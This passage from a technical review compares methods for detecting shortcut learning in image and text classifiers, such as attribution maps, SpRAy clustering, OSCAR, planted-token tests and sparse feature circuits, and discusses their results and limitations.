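|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.984 |

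The columns for images without the cue correspond to the engineer who has only untagged X-rays. On 3dshapes, the classifier could detect from a map of such an image whether the model relied on a shortcut, even if the shortcut belonged to another class. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these maps that a person could use, but this is their own judgement, not the result of a user study. Rankings of influential training images also scored above chance, at 0.80 to 0.89 on dSprites and 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. Concept-based explanations scored 0.57 to 0.74.

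The black background of dSprites may partly explain why the maps were less informative there. If the baseline for integrated gradients was also black, an empty corner received zero attribution on every map, so the maps could not show that a model depends on whether the corner is empty. In 3dshapes the corner is coloured, so the same dependence could appear on the map. The background can't be the full explanation, because the classifier still reached 0.84 on dSprites images of the shortcut class that had no square.

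### Would the CCM notice a useless explanation?

Cardozo and colleagues also used artificial explanations to test the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed. For a model with a stripe shortcut, their "ideal" map marks only the stripe, or the place where the stripe would be if the image belongs to the shortcut class. For a clean model, it marks only the shape. A "random" map is noise. The EDS is higher for the ideal maps (0.82) than for the random ones (0.51), as it should be. The CCM is 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones, so it barely distinguishes the two. K-SSD, which is supposed to be high for maps that point to the cue, is 0.965 out of 1 for the random maps.

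This is a serious objection to the CCM as Cardozo and colleagues computed it, but it may not apply to the original experiment, where the similarity of two random images was close to zero, not 0.996. The SSIM formula contains small constants that prevent division by zero. If the values in two maps are tiny compared with these constants, SSIM rates the maps as nearly identical whatever they show. A difference in how the two teams scaled their maps could therefore explain the discrepancy. The original CCM values would then be sound measurements, although they would still lack a baseline.

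The EDS may also reflect differences between the models other than reliance on the cue. The ideal maps scored 0.82, while the real maps from 3dshapes scored up to 1.00, although the two figures come from different datasets. The ideal maps lost most of their points on images of other classes without the stripe, where by design they look the same for both kinds of model. On 3dshapes, the real maps differed even on images of other classes without the cue. The shortcut may have changed how the models process every image, as Cardozo and colleagues suggest. But the classifier learns to separate two groups of models and can use any difference between them, including side effects of training on different data that are unrelated to reliance on the cue. A third group of models, trained with the cue spread evenly over all classes, would help to settle this. Clark and colleagues included such a group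 in their watermark experiment.

Even if the signal is entirely due to the shortcut, the engineer can't use it, because to train the classifier she would need dozens of models that rely on the tag and dozens that don't, and she could only make them if she already knew about the tag. Each score in the table comes from a classifier trained and tested on the same cue. A classifier that was trained on squares and stripes and could then recognise a noise shortcut would be much closer to a detector of unknown shortcuts.

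### Clustering the maps of one model

The engineer may have thousands of X-rays, and she can compare the model's attribution maps for them. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) introduced a procedure for this called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). They reported a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph rather than by the animal's shape. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the procedure step by step in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

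It starts with a map for every image, usually from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This attribution method takes the model's output and passes it backwards through the layers, and each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a "horse" score of 6 is the sum of 4 from one unit and 2 from another, those units receive relevances of 4 and 2. The process continues down to the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score.

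The next step is to measure how similar the maps are. One option is to set the similarity of maps h_i and h_j to

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

if one is among the other's nearest neighbours, and to 0 otherwise. The number σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. These values form a matrix S, from which one computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of S. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates in place of its thousands of pixels.

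For example, suppose the first two of four horse photographs have the tag. The two tagged photographs' maps have similarity 1 to each other, as do the two untagged photographs' maps, and all other entries of S are 0. The smallest eigenvalue of L is then 0, which occurs twice, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first two photographs get the coordinates (1, 0), and the last two get (0, 1). Any standard clustering algorithm can separate these points. Real maps are much messier, but Delzer and Bender obtained two clear clusters from a digit classifier after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all the other digits white. One cluster contained the zeros that the model recognised by colour, and the other contained those it recognised by shape.

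The method does not label the clusters, so an engineer has to look at the images in each one. She might notice, for example, that the horses in one cluster all have a copyright tag, and decide that the tag is irrelevant to whether something is a horse. A major advantage of the method is that she does not have to think of the tag beforehand. She needs images that contain the cue and enough knowledge of the task to recognise it as irrelevant, but she does not need a second model or labels for the cue. She also inspects a few clusters instead of thousands of maps.

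A cluster like this only suggests that the model uses the tag. Attribution maps highlight watermarks even in models that never learned to use them, so the maps of tagged photographs might form a cluster either way. She would still have to paste the tag onto other photographs to check whether it changes the model's predictions.

The similarity formula also favours cues that stay in the same place. It compares two maps pixel by pixel, so maps with equally bright spots in different corners are far apart, even if both spots mark the same tag. Computing the maps at a deeper layer can help, because the units there may respond to the tag wherever it is. It can also separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a texture and a colour cast. But people can't read these maps directly, so whoever inspects the clusters has to work out what the images in each one have in common.

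### How well clustering works when exceptions are rare

Delzer and Bender wanted to know whether SpRAy could label every image in a dataset by whether it contains the cue. Several methods for removing shortcuts need such labels. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one cue:

- *Squares*, synthetic images where the brightness of the background predicts the brightness of a small square
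- *Smiling*, celebrity faces where the opacity of a watermark predicts a smile
- *Blond*, celebrity faces where gender predicts hair colour
- *Camelyon17*, tissue slides where a hospital's colour cast predicts cancer
- *Follicles*, microscope images where the size of an ovarian follicle predicts its stage of growth

They did not change the follicle data. From each of the other datasets, they made two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the cue agrees with the label in 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it agrees in 98% of the images in one class and 50% in the other. A training set of 800 images contains only eight images with the rarest combination of cue and label, and the validation set contains two.

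Models trained on these data relied heavily on the cues. On symmetric Squares, the model classified 97.5% of validation images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on balanced test data was 1.8%.

SpRAy did not give usable labels for four of the nine versions: symmetric Smiling, symmetric Camelyon17 and both versions of Blond. Elsewhere, however, the paper mentions a result with SpRAy labels on symmetric Smiling, so one of these statements must be wrong. Delzer and Bender attribute the failures on Blond to the complexity of the cue, since a model can infer gender from a beard, make-up, eyebrows and many other features, and no single pattern appears in the maps.

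The other failures suggest that clustering also struggles when nearly every image in a class has the cue, because there are very few maps without it for contrast. SpRAy worked on the asymmetric versions of Smiling and Camelyon17 but apparently not on the symmetric ones, even though the watermark is always in the same corner. In the asymmetric versions, one class has about 200 training images with the cue and 200 without it, so clustering has two large groups of maps to separate. In a symmetric version, each class has 392 images of one kind and eight of the other. The knee model would be an extreme case, because every Grade 2 X-ray in its training set has the tag. The engineer might get a single cluster of Grade 2 maps and would have to notice the tag in it without help.

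The successes also required a lot of work. Delzer and Bender tried several layers, numbers of eigenvectors, ways of shrinking the maps and clustering algorithms, and sometimes labelled clusters by hand. They could recognise a good clustering because they already knew what the cue was, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could have reproduced the results. This seriously limits SpRAy's main advantage, since a user who must choose among dozens of clusterings needs some idea of what the right one looks like.

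Repairs depend on the labels. Symmetric Camelyon17 is one of the datasets for which SpRAy gave no usable labels. When Delzer and Bender provided the true labels, one method raised worst-group accuracy on it from 9.2% to 68.7%. The method estimates a direction for the cue from the model's activations, much as TCAV does, and then continues training with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to that direction. Where SpRAy did provide labels, repairs generally worked less well than with the true labels, though some worked better, probably by luck. The rarest groups have only two validation images each, so accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose the best version of a repaired model.

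Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that did best overall, needs no cue labels. It alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If the model's answer switches to "smiling" when only the watermark has become bolder, the teacher still labels the person as not smiling, and the altered image joins the training data with its original label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 88.3% on symmetric Squares but fell from 42.1% to 36.2% on asymmetric Camelyon17. The teacher only has to be able to do the task, not identify the cue, but in the experiments it was a model trained on balanced data, which an engineer with an unknown shortcut doesn't have. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

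### Comparing a model with a detector for the suspected attribute

People cannot recognise some shortcuts by looking at a cluster. For example, clinicians generally cannot tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but neural networks can, so a model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease might use sex as a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR for such cases. The auditor has to name the attribute she suspects, and OSCAR estimates whether the model uses it and where in the image.

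OSCAR compares three models. The test model is the one suspected of using a shortcut. The attribute model predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The balanced model is trained for the same task as the test model, but on data in which the attribute is roughly unrelated to the label. For each model, OSCAR divides every test image into the same regions, averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions by importance. The model's rank profile is the median rank of each region over all test images.

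If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its profile should resemble that of the attribute model. But any two models that look at faces will have somewhat similar profiles, because both will rank the face above the background. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the balanced model can account for. If T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and balanced models, it is

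$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose T and A each correlate with B at 0.8. If they correlate with each other at 0.64, their partial correlation controlling for B is 0, so everything they share is also shared with B. If they correlate at 0.9, the partial correlation is (0.9 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.72, so they share something that the balanced model lacks.

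Achara and colleagues deliberately trained test models on very skewed data. In the set for predicting hair colour from celebrity faces, only 25 of the 5,000 men were blond, and all but 25 of the 5,000 women were. They built a similar set of chest X-rays for predicting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with sex as the attribute, and another of brain scans for predicting Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour, 0.76 to 0.92 for effusion and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease.

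High partial correlations are weak evidence of a shortcut unless models without one score lower, so the researchers also made the training data gradually less skewed. As the number of exceptions in each group rose from 25 to 2,000, worst-group accuracy improved and the partial correlations fell, towards zero for the chest X-rays and below zero for the faces. A probe could not have shown this change, because it could read gender from the last hidden layer of one of the hair-colour models almost as well with balanced data (AUROC 0.972) as with the most skewed data (0.982). Both models contained information about gender, but their rank profiles suggest that only the one trained on skewed data relied on it much.

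OSCAR's significance tests are less reliable than its correlations. It calculates p-values by shuffling the regions and checking how often the shuffled profiles correlate as strongly as the real ones. By default, the maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50 this layer divides the image into only 7 × 7 cells, and OSCAR enlarges the result before dividing it into as many as 256 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar scores in every model. Shuffling removes this similarity, which probably makes the p-values too small.

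OSCAR also requires labels for the attribute, enough exceptions to train a balanced model, and images that are roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the body in each. An auditor with these labels can measure worst-group accuracy directly, and one with a balanced model might use it in place of the suspect model. OSCAR adds a map of where the attribute model and the test model agree. This could be useful for an attribute like sex, where the auditor knows what to suspect but not what it looks like in a scan. It would be less useful for a hospital tag, because the auditor would already know where to look.

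### Several patterns in one dataset

OSCAR produces one profile for the whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the partial correlations separately for each image. This gives two maps per image. One shows the regions that support the test model's agreement with the attribute model, and the other shows the regions that support its agreement with the balanced model. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique, then expresses each pair of maps as a mixture of eight patterns that recur across the dataset. This in effect reintroduces clustering, but the maps being clustered already relate to a named attribute.

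To test whether the patterns are useful, they split each test set in half, used one half to estimate how often the model errs on images with each pattern, and ranked the images in the other half by expected risk. An auditor who inspected a random 20% of the images would find about 20% of the errors. The table shows how many she would find by inspecting the 20% with the highest expected risk, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and for ResNet-50. The last three columns show the transformer's accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst combinations of class and attribute. "After repair" means after an attempt to correct the model using the maps.

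| Dataset | Task and attribute | Errors found (transformer / ResNet) | Gap before | Gap after repair | Gap of balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour, gender | 63.5% / 59.3% | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion, sex | 57.1% / 40.2% | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, background | 48.1% / 73.8% | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour, medical centre | 43.4% / 46.2% | 32 | 25 | 11 |
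| ISIC2019 | Melanoma, image source | 40.2% / 31.5% | 38 | 32 | 14 |

On CelebA, the transformer misclassifies about 64 of the 500 images in the second half. The 100 riskiest images contain about 41 of these errors, while a random 100 would contain about 13. This would save an auditor a lot of time, but random inspection is a weak baseline. The auditor has gender labels, so she could directly inspect the blond men, who were rare in the skewed training data. One of the patterns identified a similar group. Of the ten images that expressed it most strongly, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model misclassified nine.

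The selection is also less stable than one might expect from the averages. When Achara and colleagues repeated the procedure with independently trained models, any two selections shared only 26% to 53% of their images, compared with 20% expected by chance. For effusion with the transformer, replacing just the balanced model reduced the share of errors found from 58.9% to 46.5%.

The repair changes the model's internal activations without retraining it. It weakens them at locations where the shortcut map dominates and strengthens them where the task map does, then recomputes the maps and suppresses the remaining shortcut regions, for five rounds in total. The gap shrank on all five datasets, and overall accuracy barely fell. But the balanced model had an even smaller gap on every dataset, and the auditor must train that model before she can produce the maps. The repair helped least on skin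 lesions and tissue slides, where the cue is staining, colour or resolution. These affect the whole image, so suppressing particular regions can't remove them.

The maps are easy to misread. A region supports the agreement between two models if both rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. A bright region on a shortcut map may therefore be one that both models barely used. Achara and colleagues warn against treating the maps as causal evidence.

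They also acknowledge that the method examines one known attribute at a time. If the auditor doesn't know which attribute to examine, they suggest starting with slice discovery methods, which search for subsets of the data on which a model performs badly. This would not help the engineer much with the knee model, which makes few errors as long as the tag also marks Grade 2 in her test set.

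## Attribution on planted word shortcuts in text classifiers

Attribution is in one respect easier to use on text than on X-rays, because it scores words, and someone who sees a high score on an actor's name at least knows which word to investigate. This only helps if the scores are right, and popular methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues applied four of them to a film-review sentence classified by BERT, a widely used language model. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from another and a middling one from a third. A developer who suspected that the model had attached a sentiment to the name could not have told from these scores whether it had.

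To find out which attribution methods to trust, the researchers planted words that they knew the models relied on and checked which methods ranked those words at the top. On BERT, a very simple gradient score nearly always ranked them there, while integrated gradients often failed to. A developer who uses such a test to choose a method must guess what type of shortcut her model has learned, but not the specific words.

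### Planting the words

The researchers sampled texts from an existing dataset, inserted nonsense tokens at random positions and set each label according to a rule. Adding these synthetic texts made the dataset 20% larger. They used three types of rule. The ordered-pair sentence below is their example, and the others are adapted from it. Label 0 is negative and label 1 is positive.

| Type | Example | Label |
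|---|---|---|
| Single token: one token determines the label | "a charming and zeroa fun movie" | 0 |
| Token in context: the token counts only if a second special token is present | "a charming contoken and zeroa fun movie" | 0 |
| Ordered pair: the token that comes first determines the label | "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" | 0 |

Under either of the two-token rules, "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, 1. The researchers also added texts with only one of the two tokens to the training data, so that a model could not succeed by looking for a single token. The two tokens of a shortcut were at most 50 tokens apart.

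The accuracy of close to 100% mentioned earlier on texts with the shortcut shows that a model learned the rule. The chance-level accuracy of 50% for a model trained on the original data shows that other words in those texts don't give the label away. Human annotations of the important words would be a poor substitute for these checks because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, they cannot establish on their own what a model relies on.

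### Precision and rank

Let k be the number of tokens in the shortcut, which is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other types. Precision@k is the share of the top k places in a method's ranking that go to shortcut tokens, averaged over the test set D:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap \mathrm{gt}(x)|}{k}$$

Here top_k(x) is the set of the k highest-ranked tokens in text x, and gt(x) is the set of shortcut tokens. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all of them:

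$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\min\{r : \mathrm{gt}(x)\subseteq \mathrm{top}_r(x)\}$$

(This formula follows the researchers' verbal definition, since their printed one seems to have the two sets the wrong way round.)

Suppose a method ranks the words of the ordered-pair sentence as "onea", "charming", "fun", "zeroa", "movie", "and", "a". One of the top two words, "onea", is a shortcut token, so the precision is 1/2. The other shortcut token, "zeroa", is fourth, so the rank is 4. If the method puts both shortcut tokens on top in a second text, its precision there is 1 and its rank is 2. Over the two texts, its mean precision is then 0.75 and its mean rank is 3. The lowest possible mean rank for a two-token shortcut is 2.

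### Which methods found the words

The researchers used three English datasets. SST2 contains short film-review texts of about 20 tokens, IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. For each combination of dataset and shortcut type, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older network that processes text in sequence.

Both networks represent a token as a vector of several hundred numbers, so its gradient is also a vector, which an attribution method has to reduce to one score. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4). Its L2 norm, or length, is 5, and its mean is −0.5. Another common method, gradient × input, takes the dot product with the token's own vector. If that vector is (4, 3), the score is 12 − 12 = 0. The same word can therefore rank first by one method and far lower by another.

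The table shows precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Integrated gradients uses 1,000 steps, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and a zero vector for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 masked copies of each text.

| Model and method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
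| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
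| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient averages 0.98 over the nine combinations. Earlier work had sometimes dismissed this score because it is never negative and so can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. Integrated gradients, which has a much stronger theoretical justification, averages 0.66, and the table shows one of its better configurations. Its precision on the single token in SST2 falls from 0.71 to 0.29 when the baseline is a zero vector. With the padding token as the baseline and probabilities in place of raw output scores, its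 precision on the ordered pair in SST2 is 0.10, no better than that of a random ranking.

Using more steps didn't help much. In all nine combinations, integrated gradients with the zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input, which uses just one gradient. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector before processing it further. Shrinking the vector towards zero would then barely change what the rest of the network receives, so the path from the baseline would add almost no information.

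For the single token in IMDB, the mean of the gradient has a precision of 0.41, far above chance, but a mean rank of 132, which is worse than the 120 of a random ranking. The planted token therefore comes first in 41% of the reviews, and its average rank in the others must be about 223, which is near the bottom. The method does give the token an extreme score, but whether that score is positive or negative seems to be close to random. Bastings and colleagues think that the use of averaged scores also explains why a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

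The order is nearly reversed for the LSTM, where integrated gradients averages 0.88 and the L2 norm only 0.61. On two-token shortcuts, the L2 norm has a precision of about 0.5, typically because it ranks one token at the top and misses the other. For the ordered pair in IMDB, finding both tokens requires reading 50 words down the ranking. The researchers suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy. LIME is the most consistent method, at 0.83 for BERT and 0.85 for the LSTM, but it has to run the model thousands of times for each text. Its precision also depends on its settings, and on SST2 it falls from 0.88 to 0.62 for the token-in-context shortcut when words are replaced with BERT's mask token instead of its unknown-word token.

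Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. More importantly, the researchers report no rankings for models that had seen the planted tokens but did not rely on them. In images, attribution methods highlight watermarks even for models that never learned to use them. If the methods also highlight rare words in text, some of the 0.98 reflects how unusual "zeroa" is, and a high rank would be weaker evidence of a shortcut.

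### What the developer has to guess

A developer can use the protocol to choose a method if she can say what type of shortcut she is worried about. For example, Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a BERT classifier has learned a simple word pattern. She doesn't need to know the specific cue, such as "zeroa" or Clint Eastwood. But if she guesses the wrong type, she may choose a method that misses the shortcut. Someone with an LSTM who tested methods only on single tokens would find gradient × input perfect on all three datasets. On IMDB, that method would then miss most of a token-in-context shortcut (0.35), and she would have to read 212 words down the ranking, on average, to find both tokens.

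Some shortcuts don't consist of particular words. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may just count the words they share. The researchers say the protocol should be repeated for such shortcuts, and they doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

The planted shortcuts were also unusually easy to notice. "Zeroa" looks out of place in a film review, whereas an actor's name or a gendered word in a biography might seem like reasonable evidence. The planted tokens always determined the label when the rule applied. By contrast, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varied how strongly planted words correlated with the label in Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. Planted words had larger average scores than other words, but their scores fell as the correlation weakened.

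The developer must also look at texts that contain the shortcut, and these texts may be rare. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, consider it tedious and often infeasible to read highlights one text at a time, so they combine the scores over a whole dataset. A name that ranks near the top in hundreds of reviews might then stand out even if the developer had not suspected names. This is the same idea as clustering the heatmaps of images, but a list of words is much easier to read than a cluster of heatmaps.

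### Why one score per word can't show the rule

Even a perfect ranking only identifies the words. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if "zeroa" and "onea" are present and 0 if they are absent. One model computes x₁x₂, so it responds only to both tokens together. Another computes (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each token counts separately. For a text with both tokens and a baseline with neither, integrated gradients gives x₁ in the first model a score of

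$$(1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and x₂ gets the same. In the second model both derivatives are always 1/2, so both scores are again 1/2. The maps are identical, but deleting "onea" lowers the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to 1/2. As Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, put it, such methods lump interactions together, so one can't tell whether a word's large score comes from the word alone or from its combination with others.

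A shortcut based on token order is no easier to identify. An ideal attribution method would rank "zeroa" and "onea" highest both in a negative text and in a positive text with the tokens reversed. The developer would have to notice that the order differs, or swap the tokens and run the model again.

### Scores for sets of words

Interaction-based explanations give scores to sets of words as well as to single words. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed a version that starts by masking every possible subset of the words. If v(T) is the model's output when only the words in T are visible, the interaction of a set S is

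$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For a pair, this is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). The first model above gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the pair and 0 for each token. The second gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 for the pair and 1/2 for each token. So interactions distinguish the two models that integrated gradients could not. They still don't show order, because masking leaves the remaining words where they were. With an ordered-pair shortcut, the developer would see a strong interaction between the tokens, but would have to compare texts in which the interaction's sign differs to learn that order matters.

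The group also uses OR interactions, which take effect if any word in the set is visible. The interactions always add up to the model's output on every masked version of the text. This follows from algebra and would hold even if v were a table of random numbers, but the group treats it as a guarantee that the interactions are faithful. The better evidence is that few interactions are large. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a text usually yields 50 to 150 large interactions, which closely reproduce the model's output on arbitrary masked versions. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) tries to prove that well-trained networks usually behave this way.

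The computation required is a serious obstacle to finding unknown shortcuts. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, a 20-token SST2 text has more than a million, and a whole IMDB review has too many to evaluate. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) makes a related calculation feasible by assuming that words interact mainly with their neighbours, but this could easily miss an interaction between two tokens 50 words apart. The alternative is to test a few words chosen in advance, which may leave out a word nobody suspected.

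Zhang's group took this second route in a study of legal language models, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024). Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case, and a panel of 16 experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it contained a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. In all four models tested, including two built for law, more than half of the interaction strength was unreliable, even when the model's judgment was correct.

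In one case, Andy bites Charlie, then Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. When SaulLM, one of the legal models, judged Andy guilty of assault, "bit" contributed 0.33 and "slightly injured" 0.47. But "with a shovel" contributed 0.93 and "death" −1.04, though both relate to Bob's attack. Only 41.5% of SaulLM's interaction strength was reliable, compared with 44.5% for the other legal model.

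These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Four of the ten phrases in this case were relevant, so a model that spread its effects evenly over single phrases would score 40%. The measure also adds up absolute values, even though the contributions of "with a shovel" and "death" largely cancel, so Bob's actions may have influenced the verdict on Andy less than the percentage suggests.

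A second case provides better evidence of a shortcut. In this case, Andy is robbed, and SaulLM's output changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned" when the researchers changed his occupation from judge to volunteer. Changing it to programmer had the same effect, while changing it to lawyer or policeman left the judgment unchanged. Someone could find this by swapping occupations without computing any interactions, although a high score on "a judge" might lead them to try it.

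Interactions may also be unstable. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that a little noise in the output can change them considerably, especially for large sets. This makes sense because the interaction of ten phrases is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, each with its own error. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to prompts, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their example cases, 60–80% of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. They interpret this as a hidden weakness of the models, but it could partly be a weakness of the measurement. Either way, a shortcut that appears in one prompt may be absent in the next.

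Jumelet and Zuidema ran the closest equivalent of the planted-word test for interaction methods. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so they knew which symbols had to interact. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match. They scored each method by how highly it ranked that pair, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. Archipelago scored 1.00 when the baseline came from invalid strings and 0.24 when it came from valid ones. Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to pairs, scored 0.31 with the invalid baseline and 1.00 with the valid one. Someone who didn't know the rule would have no obvious way to choose the baseline.

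None of these studies hid a planted shortcut from the person reading the interactions. The legal experts knew which phrases should not matter before they saw any scores, and Jumelet and Zuidema knew the grammar. The studies therefore did not test whether interactions would lead anyone to an unknown shortcut.

### Actor names in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic cue in GPT-2, a generative language model that is tiny by current standards. They edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The model relied heavily on these names even with them in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Replacing the original actor's name with the one planted in negative reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and using the one planted in positive reviews cut accuracy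 on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

They traced this to a few attention heads, the components that copy information from one token's position to another. These heads responded to the name and pushed the model towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. The researchers turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA), which gives token i the score

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1} W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)$$

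The sum runs over the heads h in layers l that affect the answer most. A is the head's attention to token i from the final position T, where the model gives its answer. The other factor, LD, measures how strongly the information the head would copy from token i favours one label over the other. HTA needs one run of the model per text, while LIME needed 3,000.

To compare methods, they inserted either the "bad" actor or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and checked how well each method's scores on the name separated the two groups. HTA and LIME did better than integrated gradients. HTA also left a wider gap between the groups than LIME, which makes it easier to set a threshold from a few examples. Because the random names are in the same places, this design partly controls for false alarms, which Bastings and colleagues did not do. With the heads switched off, misleading names lowered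 accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point.

The comparison leaves out the L2 norm of the gradient, the best method for BERT, so it doesn't show whether HTA improves on the simplest option. It also covers only the scores on names. A developer who didn't already suspect actors' names would see their scores among those of every other word, including words like "good" and "boring" that should score high. HTA might even mislead her, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that has processed the whole review properly may store its conclusion at the final full stop, and HTA would then attribute the prediction to the full stop.

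Changing a suspicious word tests whether the classifier relies on it. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) does this systematically, using attribution to guide which parts of a text to alter and then analysing the model's failures. Recurring problems include over-reliance on named entities and topical keywords. Such a test can confirm that a highlighted word matters, but it can't show how many shortcuts the attribution scores missed.

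## Removing gender from a profession classifier with a sparse feature circuit

Eshuijs and colleagues made GPT-2 much less sensitive to planted actors' names by switching off a few attention heads, but they knew the names before they looked for the heads. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that does not require knowing the shortcut in advance. They trained a classifier that guessed people's professions mostly from their gender. Then they listed the sparse features with the largest effects on its answers, read through them, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to a profession. After a little retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on data in which gender and profession were unrelated.

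This is good evidence that their procedure, SHIFT, can remove a shortcut like gender. It is much weaker evidence that SHIFT can remove unknown shortcuts, because the people who read the list had themselves chosen gender as the shortcut.

### Making sparse features part of the model

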